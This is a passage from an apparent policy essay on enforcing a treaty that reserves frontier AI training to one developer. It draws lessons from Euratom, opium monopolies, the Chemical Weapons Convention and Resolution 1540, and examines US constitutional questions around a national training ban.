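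The Euratom Supply Agency's small contract team handled 259 transactions in 2024, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to the Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The founders had planned to fund the Agency through a charge on transactions. The Council postponed the charge indefinitely in 1960, and the Agency has to rely on the EU budget, according to its *Financial autonomy* page.

The Euratom Supply Agency's power to refuse contracts has some effect. In 2024 it negotiated the terms of more contracts because of the risks that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Yet Russian uranium made up 15.98 per cent of deliveries to EU power companies in 2025, as World Nuclear News reported in *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. Deliveries of Russian enrichment rose from 2.45 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) in 2024 to 2.735 million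 in the latest figures, according to S&P Global, though Russia's share of the market fell. The Agency cannot make fuel, so an official who blocks a Russian delivery has to consider what the reactor will use instead.

The same could happen to an exclusive AI developer. If its laboratory fell behind, or members wanted more models than it could train, it might start approving companies' training runs and signing them as its own. It would still have a monopoly in law, but in practice it would be a licensing office with ten days to review each file.

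### National opium agencies

Governments first tried to control the legal drug trade through licences. According to the United Nations' legal history of the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, treaties of 1912 and 1925 required a government licence at every stage of supply, and traders had to keep records for inspectors. The *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* added a requirement that each opium-producing country run its own opium monopoly.

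Under Article 23 of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a country that allows farmers to grow poppies for opium must control them through a government agency, and through a single agency if its constitution permits. The agency chooses the land, licenses the farmers and sets how much each may plant. Farmers must deliver their entire crop to the agency, which must buy it and take physical possession within four months of the end of the harvest. Only the agency may import, export or trade opium wholesale, or hold stocks other than those kept by drug manufacturers. A country may exempt medicinal opium from this monopoly.

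Control is weakest at the farm. Farmers cut the seed pods and scrape off the gum, so the agency depends on them to hand all of it over, and traffickers pay more than the state does. India, the main legal exporter of raw opium, can refuse to renew the licence of a farmer whose yield per hectare falls below a set minimum. Even so, Letizia Paoli and three colleagues estimated in the journal *Addiction* in 2009 that 200 to 300 tonnes a year may have leaked from India's legal production, enough to make the country perhaps the third-largest illicit producer in the world. The figure is rough because it relies partly on interviews and court records. This leakage would have happened even though the farmers had licences, known plots and a guaranteed buyer, which is much more supervision than most owners of AI chips have now.

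Turkey did better by changing what farmers delivered. It banned poppy growing in the early 1970s, then let farmers resume in 1974 on condition that they delivered the pods uncut. A factory extracts the morphine from the dried pods, known as poppy straw, by a process that is hard to copy on a farm. Inspectors can also see whether a pod has been cut. Officials have reported little diversion from Turkish fields since. The closest equivalent in AI would be chips that physically cannot take part in a large training run without permission, so that enforcement relies less on their holders' honesty.

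Poppy straw also weakened the opium monopoly. The convention requires governments to control the straw, but not to run the trade through an agency. The agencies kept their exclusive rights over opium, but most of the world's legal morphine now comes from poppy straw. More efficient training methods could shrink an AI monopoly in the same way.

Opium agencies and nuclear inspectors both rely on weighing the material. A farmer who sells opium on the side has less to deliver. Euratom's inspectors keep accounts of more than 539,000 tonnes of civil nuclear material, according to the Euratom Supply Agency, and can look for missing amounts. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact, so no shortfall appears. Chip time is the part of AI development that an authority can measure like a harvest. The authority could calculate how much computing the imagined firm's 4,000 H100s should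 have done in a month and make the firm account for all of it, much as India compares a farmer's delivery with the minimum yield. That might expose a hidden training run, but not a copy of the finished model.

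## How states carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids its 193 members to make, hold or use chemical weapons and requires them to impose the same ban on everyone in their territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's international body, publishes a yearly count of how many members have passed the necessary laws. The Convention is therefore probably the best guide to how many governments would pass laws under an AI treaty and how long they would take.

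### What Article VII requires

The Convention is not self-executing, as the OPCW explained in *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), so a prosecutor needs a national law. Article VII sets out what that law must do.

Each member must first make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything that the Convention forbids states to do. The OPCW's checklist for legislators includes some less obvious offences, such as shipping the most dangerous chemicals to another country without advance notice.

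Each member must also apply the criminal law to its nationals abroad. Belgium, for example, must be able to prosecute a Belgian chemist who makes nerve agent in Egypt, which has not joined the Convention. This duty covers only individuals, not companies. If an AI treaty copied the clause, Belgium would have to be able to prosecute a Belgian engineer who trained a forbidden model in a non-member country, but not necessarily the Belgian company that paid for the work through a foreign subsidiary.

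Members must set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other members. According to the OPCW, one or two people in an existing ministry are enough for a country with little chemical industry, while a country with a large one may need a separate agency. Members must also tell the OPCW which laws they have passed.

Article VI requires members to declare every year what their plants did in the past year and what they expect to do in the next, as the OPCW explains in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The declarations cover chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, whereas industry often produces Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, according to the UK Government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. A ministry has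 no figures of its own for most of these plants, so it needs a law that requires companies to supply them.

The OPCW's *Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) offers governments sample wording for each duty, though its legal notice describes the text as an illustration, not a set of model provisions. One useful clause defines "Convention" to include any later amendments that bind the state. A footnote suggests that traders should alert the national authority when they doubt a buyer's purpose, for example because the buyer is unlikely to have a lawful use for so much of the chemical.

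### One small facility per state

The Convention allows small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals because laboratories need them to test gas masks, develop antidotes and do medical research. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the conditions. A member that produces these chemicals must generally do so at a "single small-scale facility" that it has approved. No member may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. A tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, so the cap mainly stops a member from building up a military stockpile.

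Other conditions restrict the equipment. No reaction vessel at the facility may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. The member must send the OPCW a detailed technical description at least 180 days before a new facility opens, and inspectors then monitor it through visits and on-site instruments.

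The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member approve a single small-scale facility for making Schedule 1 chemicals, and it caps the quantity produced there. This is one of the closest parallels in arms control to reserving frontier training for one developer. An AI treaty might similarly allow each member one public cluster for testing the exclusive developer's models and cap the number of chips there. Inspectors could count the chips without understanding the research.

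The chemical rule is looser than its name suggests. A member may approve a second site that makes up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and any number of research, medical or pharmaceutical sites, each with the same annual limit. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare anything. That exemption is fairly safe for nerve agents, because 100 grams is too little to equip an army. A similar exemption would be riskier for AI, because a small experiment might reveal a training method that makes every larger cluster more powerful.

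The Convention also allows each state its own facility, so no member has to rely on a foreign laboratory for its antidotes. Most members of an AI monopoly would have to rely on an exclusive developer abroad for their frontier models.

### The American Act of 1998

The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998. Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon, or to help, attempt or conspire to do so. The law applies to Americans anywhere in the world and to foreigners who attack Americans abroad.

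A court can impose a prison sentence of any length, and if the crime kills someone, the sentence is life imprisonment or death. The Attorney General can also bring a civil case, in which the government only has to show that a violation was more likely than not. The maximum civil penalty is $100,000 per violation, which would be too small for AI. At two dollars per chip-hour, the imagined firm's 36-day training run on 4,000 H100s would cost about $6.9 million in rent alone.

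The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 1998) defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless someone intends it for a permitted use, such as farming or medicine, and its type and quantity suit that use. This definition covers newly invented poisons that are on no list, but it could also cover many ordinary chemicals. The Supreme Court read the offence more narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014). A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would not depend on purpose in this way.

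The Act makes the State Department the national authority. The department must ensure that regulations require any company to keep records and open them to officials if it makes, processes, uses or trades in chemicals covered by the Convention, or proposes to do so, according to the U.S. Code's *Reports required by United States National Authority*. The maximum fine for a record-keeping violation is $5,000, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Penalties*.

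Before OPCW inspectors enter an American plant, the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the government to ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can get an administrative warrant. A judge must issue it promptly once the government swears, among other things, that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it under the agreed procedures. At most plants, the warrant is available only if the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. If AI companies were inspected on the same annual schedule, one could start and finish a 36-day training run between visits.

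A challenge inspection, which one member requests because it suspects another of cheating, is harder to arrange. If the owner refuses consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The accusing state might have to reveal secret intelligence to an American judge. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so it is unknown how well this would work.

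The U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2020) sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for wilfully blocking an authorised inspection, and each day counts as a separate violation. Under the same penalty, an AI firm that kept inspectors out for all of a 36-day training run would owe at most $900,000. The firm might be willing to pay that for a frontier model, so an AI law would need larger penalties or a power to shut the site down.

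The President may also refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection could threaten national security. The Convention allows a state to hide sensitive equipment from challenge inspectors under negotiated rules, but not to turn the inspectors away. Using this power to block a challenge inspection would therefore probably break the treaty, even though American law allows it. If a law on AI inspections used the same wording, a President could justify refusing access to almost any large AI data centre, because governments already regard advanced AI as a matter of national security.

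Congress also forbade anyone to send samples from an inspection to a laboratory outside the United States, so they have to be tested on site or in an American laboratory. The OPCW relies on a network of laboratories in different countries so that nobody has to trust the inspected state's own chemists. A similar rule for AI would mean that inspectors had to analyse training logs on computers in the host country, and they would need a way to check that nobody had tampered with those computers.

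American law also gives company secrets strong protection. Inspectors may not examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the Convention requires it. This rule protects the kind of research data that includes the training code Scher and colleagues want international inspectors to review. If an OPCW inspector leaks a company's secrets, the company can sue the American government for compensation, and once it has made an initial case, the government has to disprove it. The President must also sanction any foreign government that he determines helped disclose the secrets. Congress would probably want at least as much protection for AI code, and a single leaked training method could lead to a far larger claim than a leaked chemical industry secret.

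Australia had its law ready three years before the Convention took effect, and it relies more on advance permission than the American system of reports does. The law makes it an offence to produce listed chemicals except as a permit allows, to breach a permit's conditions or to interfere with monitoring equipment (Australian Government, 1994). It also sets up a controller of permits, a public register and national inspectors. Permits suit frontier training better than reports, because a court could convict a firm for training without a permit even if the run was still far below the limit.

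### How many members passed the laws

By 31 July 2025, 130 of the OPCW's 193 members had laws covering everything on its minimum list, according to its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 36 had laws covering part of the list, and 27 had reported none. The list includes definitions, bans, penalties, application to nationals abroad and controls on listed chemicals. Every member except Somalia had named a national authority.

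Progress has been slow. When members agreed an action plan in October 2003, about a third of them had laws covering all the key areas. The OPCW adopted its current criteria in 2013, so older figures are only roughly comparable with later ones. The table combines the 2025 report with figures from the OPCW (2021).

| Year | Full law | Partial law | No law reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 107 | 35 | 47 |
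| 2021 | 118 | 40 | 35 |
| 2024 | 128 | 36 | 29 |
| 2025 | 130 | 36 | 27 |

Since 2013 the number of members with full laws has grown by about two a year. At that rate the remaining 63 would need about thirty more years. Progress is slow mostly because some governments have more urgent business, others lose momentum after an election, and a few lack lawyers who can draft the text. Of the 27 members without a reported law, 25 have at some point told the OPCW of a draft, but the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and plan to start again.

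For AI, which countries lack full laws matters more than how many do. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all have full laws. Most of the countries without one have few AI chips, although Iceland, which hosts sizeable data centres, has only a partial law. Some important places are outside the Convention. Israel signed but never ratified it, and Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, cannot join because the UN doesn't recognise it as a state. An AI treaty could therefore cover most of the world's computing with a few dozen good laws, at least until companies began moving their chips to countries without them.

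Some members' laws have not kept up with changes to the convention, which is more worrying for AI. In 2019, after attackers had used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, members added chemicals of that type to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, it applied in the national law of only 82 members, which had either amended their laws or had laws that adopted it automatically. Another 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW what they had done. If an AI treaty lowered its computing limit every year or two, different countries would soon have different limits in force, unless their laws referred directly to the treaty's current figure.

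All these totals rely on governments' own reports. The OPCW received 136 replies to its 2025 survey and generally left a country's status unchanged if that country did not reply. Some governments contradicted their earlier reports, and some admitted that they had no complete overview of their relevant laws.

Even an accurate count of states with full laws would not measure enforcement. Russia has a full law, yet Britain blames Russian military intelligence for the Salisbury attack, and the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. Russia denies both accusations. Syria has no reported law, but international investigators found that its armed forces had used sarin in 2017, and a law aimed at private citizens would have been unlikely to stop them. Penalties also vary. Pakistan has a full law by the OPCW's count, but the copy of its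 ordinance on Derechos sets a maximum fine of 10,000 rupees (now less than $50) for unauthorised dealing in listed chemicals.

Prosecution figures would help only a little in judging whether these laws work. A country with no prosecutions may have an effective law that deters everyone, or police who never look for violations. Most companies also have little use for chemical weapons, so they may never seriously test a weak law. Many companies want frontier models, however, and would test a similarly weak AI law almost immediately.

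### Resolution 1540

The Convention binds only states that join it, and many of those still had no working law to carry it out in 2004. The UN Security Council had just learned how a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology through companies in several countries. In April 2004, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council make decisions that bind every UN member.

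Resolution 1540 requires states to pass and enforce laws that forbid any "non-State actor" to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. The laws must also forbid attempting, assisting or financing any of these acts. States must account for and guard related materials, police their borders and control exports. A non-state actor is a person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority, so the resolution does not require any government to give up its own weapons.

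A committee of the UN Security Council tracks what each state has done to carry out Resolution 1540. Its experts fill in a table for each country, called a matrix, using the country's own reports and other official information. The table has several hundred entries, which record, for example, whether the country has a law against possessing biological weapons and a penalty for breaking it. A filled entry usually means only that a relevant law exists, and the committee does not treat the matrices as a test of compliance.

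Resolution 1540 sets no penalty for states that fail to legislate. Its committee can ask for information and match states with donors who offer legal help, but it cannot investigate or fine anyone. The Security Council could impose sanctions by a separate decision, but it would be unlikely to do so over a late export-control law.

In its 2022 review, the committee found that states had made progress since the previous review in 2016 but that gaps remained. It described full implementation as a long-term task. All but a handful of UN members had sent at least one report. The Council responded by extending the committee's mandate for ten years, to November 2032, without adding penalties. After 18 years of binding duties, many states had accepted the rule but had not finished writing it into law, much as under the Convention.

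Some governments objected in 2004 that the Security Council was legislating through Resolution 1540. India argued that the UN Charter lets the Council respond to particular threats but not write general laws for the world, and that states should negotiate such rules in a treaty they are free to refuse. The Council has 15 members, and five of them can veto any resolution that would bind them. The resolution's supporters replied that existing treaties dealt mainly with governments, that terrorists would not wait for a new one, and that every UN member had agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. They also pointed out that each state could still choose its own laws.

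The reply is fairly convincing when there is an urgent gap to fill, but less so for a duty with no end date. In practice, states have largely settled the matter by complying. Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540 despite its doubts, and India passed a broad law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005.

A similar resolution on AI could oblige every UN member, including countries that had refused to join the treaty, to ban private frontier training. It would probably also help members defend the ban in a trade dispute, because trade law has an exception for duties under the UN Charter. But either the United States or China could veto it. A ban that applied only to non-state actors would also leave government laboratories free to train frontier models. If the resolution reserved frontier training for a developer that the permanent members controlled, India's objection would be much stronger than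 in 2004, because the Council would be giving its most powerful members a valuable technology as well as closing a gap.

### Applying the chemical rules to AI

Much of the paperwork would transfer easily to an AI treaty. The treaty body could publish sample clauses before the treaty took effect, so that parliaments could start early, as Australia's did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country with no large computing clusters could manage with two officials and a short law. The timetable for declarations would need more change. Under the convention, a single small-scale facility must declare its planned production at least 90 days before the year begins, but an AI company may decide on a training run only weeks in advance. The company would have to declare each run separately, or ask for a yearly allowance of computing and account for its use.

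Suspicious buyers would be harder to spot for AI chips than for chemical weapons ingredients. Hardly anyone has a lawful use for sarin, so an order for one of its main ingredients gives officials good reason to ask questions. Thousands of companies and universities have ordinary uses for AI chips, so an order for 4,000 H100s is not suspicious in itself. Chips are closer to Schedule 3 chemicals, which the OPCW checks by inspecting a sample of plants each year. Sampling can deter a factory's operators if they would have to cheat for years to build a stockpile, but a firm that needs to cheat for only 36 days could reasonably take the risk.

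Inspectors who arrive late can still find evidence of a chemical weapon. Sarin breaks down into compounds that can remain in soil for years, and a laboratory can identify them in a small sample. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model is no different afterwards from one that has answered customers' questions. If the firm has deleted its logs and moved the weights elsewhere, an inspector who arrives weeks later may find only working chips and a large electricity bill. The national law would therefore have to require the firm or its cloud provider to keep records during the training run and store them where neither could alter them.

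## The power of the United States to enact the ban

In a 2014 case on the American chemical weapons law, three of the nine Supreme Court justices would have limited Congress's power to carry out treaties. A firm challenging a training ban would probably start with their opinions. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and the firm could argue that none of them covers AI training. It could also argue that Congress had given its lawmaking power to foreigners, or that the government owed the firm compensation. The closest rulings, on migrating birds, a pesticide, tariffs and gold mines, help predict how a court would rule on AI but don't settle the question.

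### Treaty or statute

The United States could join the monopoly by treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present (67 if all 100 attend). Both houses of Congress could instead approve the agreement by ordinary statute, as they did when the country joined the World Trade Organization. The law professors Golove and Lederman consider the two methods broadly interchangeable and lean towards the statute as more democratic.

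Either way, the ban itself needs an Act of Congress, for reasons the Supreme Court explained in a Texas murder case. A Texas court had convicted José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, and sentenced him to death, although the authorities never told him of his right under a treaty to have his consulate notified. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and had to review each one's conviction and sentence. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Texas court refused.

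The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that neither the international judgment nor the President's memorandum bound Texas. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The justices read those words as a promise of future government action, which judges could not enforce directly. Miotti's draft treaty uses the same verb for the training ban, so American judges would almost certainly read it the same way.

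If the Senate approved a treaty and the House of Representatives then rejected the implementing law, the United States would be obligated to other members to impose a ban that it could not enforce. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention 18 months before it enacted the implementing statute. Congress could avoid such a gap by passing a single statute that approved the agreement and banned frontier training. Neither method would bind a future Congress, because American courts apply a later statute even when it violates an earlier treaty.

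### *Missouri v. Holland* and *Bond v. United States*

A treaty may also give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. Early in the twentieth century, Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, but two federal courts struck it down as an intrusion on the states. The United States then made a treaty with Great Britain, which acted for Canada, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law, arguing that the state owned the birds within its borders.

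In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law seven to two. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the Constitution expressly lets the federal government make treaties and lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers, so the statute was valid if the treaty was. He added that Missouri's claim to own the birds was weak, because they might be a thousand miles away within a week and only cooperation with another country could protect them.

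Like protecting migratory birds, controlling AI training calls for cooperation between countries. Model weights also cross borders, and do so quickly, but the chips stay in one place. The government's lawyer in *Holland* left open whether a treaty could protect game that never left the United States, and a state might argue that the same doubt applies to a data centre.

The ruling alarmed people who feared that presidents would use treaties to expand federal power. In the early 1950s Senator John Bricker of Ohio led a campaign for a constitutional amendment, partly to overturn *Holland*. The closest vote came in 1954, when one version fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the Senate. That version dealt with agreements that presidents make without Senate approval, and it would have left *Holland* in place.

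Sixty years later the Court had another chance to overturn *Holland* when it heard the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. Bond had discovered that her husband was the father of her closest friend's unborn child. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical on Amazon, and spread chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob at least 24 times. The friend saw and avoided the chemicals every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon.

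In *Bond v. United States*, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the chemical weapons conviction could not stand. Six of them, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, avoided the constitutional question. They explained that judges expect a clear statement from Congress before reading a federal statute to cover purely local crimes, and they found none. If the statute did cover such crimes, Roberts wrote, a parent who thought of killing the goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

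The other three justices thought that the statute plainly did cover Bond, so they had to decide whether Congress could pass it. Their objections differed:

- Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have overruled *Holland*. In his view Congress may help the President make treaties, for example by paying negotiators, but needs some other power to carry out a treaty once it exists. Under *Holland*, he wrote, Congress was "only one treaty away" from a power to legislate on anything.
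- Thomas, joined by Scalia and Justice Samuel Alito, argued that treaties may deal only with relations between nations. He admitted that it might be hard to say where purely domestic affairs begin.
- Alito, writing alone, thought that the Chemical Weapons Convention itself went too far if it obliged the United States to punish conduct like Bond's. But he accepted that the control of true chemical weapons was a matter of great international concern.

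Scalia's argument closely follows the one Nicholas Rosenkranz made in *Executing the Treaty Power* (2005). Under it, an AI treaty would give Congress no additional power to enact the ban, so Congress would have to rely on its other powers. The views of Thomas and Alito threaten the ban less. A judge who believed that an American model could endanger other countries could easily call its training an international matter, though one who doubted the danger might consider it domestic because an American firm was using American computers.

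Most scholars concluded that *Holland* had survived intact. Golove and Lederman point out that none of the radical theories won more than three votes. Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, reads the decision as leaving the last word to Congress if it states its intent clearly. Hakimi (2014), in *The Bond Court's Institutional Truce*, is less sure that Congress would want to do so, because openly asserting a power to regulate local matters would give the Court a reason to revisit *Holland*, and Congress can almost always rely on a better-established power.

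Sloss (2015), who once worked on arms-control verification for the federal government, gives the most critical reading in an article also titled *Bond v. United States*. Sloss argues that the majority misunderstood the treaty. Its negotiators had deliberately banned even small amounts of toxic chemicals held for harmful purposes, because inspectors can check a limit of zero far more easily than a small allowance. An AI treaty would likewise be harder to verify if judges read an exception for "local" training runs into the statute.

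Sloss considers Scalia's theory much worse. In the 1780s, before the present Constitution, American states broke the peace treaty with Britain and Congress could not stop them. Britain used the violations to justify keeping troops on American soil, and other European governments hesitated to sign trade treaties with a country that could not keep its promises. China might have similar doubts about an AI treaty that a single state such as Ohio could block.

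### The Commerce Clause

Congress would probably not need *Holland* for most of the ban, because the Constitution's Commerce Clause lets it regulate trade among the states and with foreign countries. In Bond's case, the prosecutors had given up the Commerce Clause argument in the trial court, so the justices never considered it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014).

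The imagined firm rents 4,000 imported chips and trains a model to sell across the country, which is commerce by almost any definition. The Supreme Court has upheld federal control of activity that was much more local. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), it let the government penalise a farmer for growing too much wheat, even though he meant to use some of it on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would together affect the national price.

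A hobbyist who trained a model out of curiosity and never shared or sold it would have a better argument. Nobody is likely to reach 10^24 FLOP at home, since a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its nominal speed would take about 79 years. But the draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval from 10^22 FLOP, which eight H100s could pass in about 36 days. The hobbyist could cite *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because having a gun in a school zone was not an economic activity. A university that trained a model on its own cluster for a research project could make a similar argument, but it would have to explain why its tuition fees, research grants and chip purchases did not make the training an economic activity.

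The government's best answer is *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Court allowed Congress to ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own medical use. The majority feared that exempting home growers would undermine control of the national market. A trained model is easier to divert than marijuana because its owner can put a copy online.

Congress could word the law to make it easier to defend in court. After *Lopez*, Congress rewrote the gun law to cover only guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected that commerce, and appeals courts have upheld the new version. An AI law could similarly cover training on chips that have crossed a state or national border, as practically all have. To satisfy *Bond*, Congress should also state that the limit applies to non-commercial training.

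If the Commerce Clause still did not authorize the ban, the government could fall back on *Holland*, but probably only if the Senate had approved a treaty. An agreement that Congress approved by statute would rest on Congress's ordinary powers. This gives a treaty one legal advantage, though it would seldom matter. In a discussion under Opinio Juris' *Bond v. United States and the Non-Use of the Treaty Power* (2013), a commenter looking for modern statutes that needed *Holland* suggested one on polar bear hunting, but another replied that Congress's power over Native American affairs would probably cover it.

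### Powers for a foreign body

Congress could probably create the monopoly itself without much legal difficulty, by banning frontier training and exempting one named developer. When an economic law favours one business over another, American courts generally ask only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason, such as keeping a dangerous technology in a single guarded laboratory. In the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that gave one company a 25-year monopoly on slaughterhouses in and around New Orleans, despite a challenge from the city's butchers. Foreign control of the developer would make Congress less likely to pass the exemption, but it probably wouldn't weaken the legal case for it.

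In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) study how American courts might treat AI licensing (Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty). They consider the due-process risks small but advise regulators to define when a developer becomes entitled to approval. Under a monopoly, no company could become entitled to train above the limit, so this advice would matter for smaller training runs, which companies could still get permission for.

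Letting a foreign body change the limit is a much harder problem. The nearest case concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned new production of methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that the member countries jointly agreed were critical. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, including 7,659 tonnes of new production, and agreed that governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed all of the new production, even though American stocks were apparently at least as large as the whole 8,942 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for breaking the countries' joint decisions.

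The group lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The D.C. Circuit held that the decisions were political commitments between governments, which American courts could not enforce. If they were law, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or let diplomats amend a treaty without the Senate. The judges imagined that the United States, France and Germany had signed a treaty to save fuel and later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. They said nobody would think that American drivers had to obey that limit.

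The judges interpreted the statute in a way that avoided deciding whether the Constitution lets Congress give a foreign body such power. Congress had come close to giving it, because the statute defines the Montreal Protocol to include any "adjustments" its members adopt, and members can use these to tighten a phase-out schedule without a new ratification. Both sides agreed that the decisions in dispute were not adjustments. However, when the members used an adjustment in 1997 to set the 2005 deadline for methyl bromide, Congress also changed the statute. It told the agency to follow the schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and not to impose a stricter one.

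A statute that banned training above "the limit in force under the treaty" would raise the question the D.C. Circuit avoided. If federal agents arrested an engineer for exceeding a limit that the treaty's Director-General had just lowered, the engineer's lawyers would argue, with a decent chance of winning, that a foreign official had created an American crime.

Congress could avoid most of this risk by having an American agency set the limit. The Supreme Court requires only that a statute give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. According to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much only twice, both times in 1935. In June 2025 it rejected another such challenge, six to three, to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company helps run the fund, but the justices accepted that the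 federal agency made all the decisions and took only non-binding advice from the company, SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* reports. An American AI agency could likewise treat the Director-General's figure as advice. But if it adopted every figure within the hour and never gave reasons, a court might doubt that the agency was making its own decisions.

Ordinary rule-making would be too slow. The Montreal Protocol's members agreed on the American allowance in late March 2004, and the Environmental Protection Agency issued its final rule on December 23. In a delay of nine months, better algorithms could leave an AI limit badly out of date. Mark and Scher also warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

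Congress could let an American official lower the computing limit temporarily, without the usual long procedure, to avoid an imminent danger to public safety. It gave the Attorney General a similar power to ban new drugs, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The Director-General would telephone, the official would sign a temporary order that day, and a fuller rule could follow while the order was in force.

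MIRI's draft creates a similar problem in individual cases, because a Chinese inspector could veto a training run in Texas. An American official could instead issue the permits and treat the inspector's objection as a reason to refuse. This arrangement would be formally stronger, but a firm would still ask the court whether the official had ever overruled an inspector.

### Existing emergency powers

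A president who could not persuade Congress might try to use an old statute instead. President Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President "regulate" imports during an emergency, to impose tariffs. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that this power does not include tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) covers the ruling and the two sets of tariffs it concerned.

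Six justices agreed on the result but divided over the major questions doctrine, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. Roberts relied on it in a part of the opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined, so that part is not a precedent, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney. Even so, six justices who held that a power to regulate imports does not include tariffs would be unlikely to read a national ban on AI training into an old statute that never mentions computers.

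Five months before the tariff ruling, Mark and Scher suggested that existing emergency powers might allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but that a licensing system would need a new Act. The ruling seems to weaken the case that emergency powers would allow such restrictions, and to strengthen the case that licensing would need a new Act. A president might still be able to block imports of AI chips.

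A new statute banning training above 10^24 FLOP would largely satisfy the doctrine, because it would make Congress's intent clear. The doctrine could become a problem again if the agency interpreted the statute too broadly, for example by requiring a licence from everyone who runs an existing model.

### Compensation for closed businesses and seized chips

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Two wartime cases show that whether the government owes compensation can depend on how it intervenes. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more essential work. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken over the mines. In 1943 the government seized coal mines to prevent a strike,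 and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Court made it pay one company for its losses.

A law that only required the imagined firm to stop training would resemble the gold mine order. Courts usually judge such a law by its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The firm could still use its chips to answer customers' questions, so the chips would keep much of their value. A laboratory that had spent years and billions of dollars on training would lose far more, and its argument about expectations would be stronger if the government had encouraged the spending.

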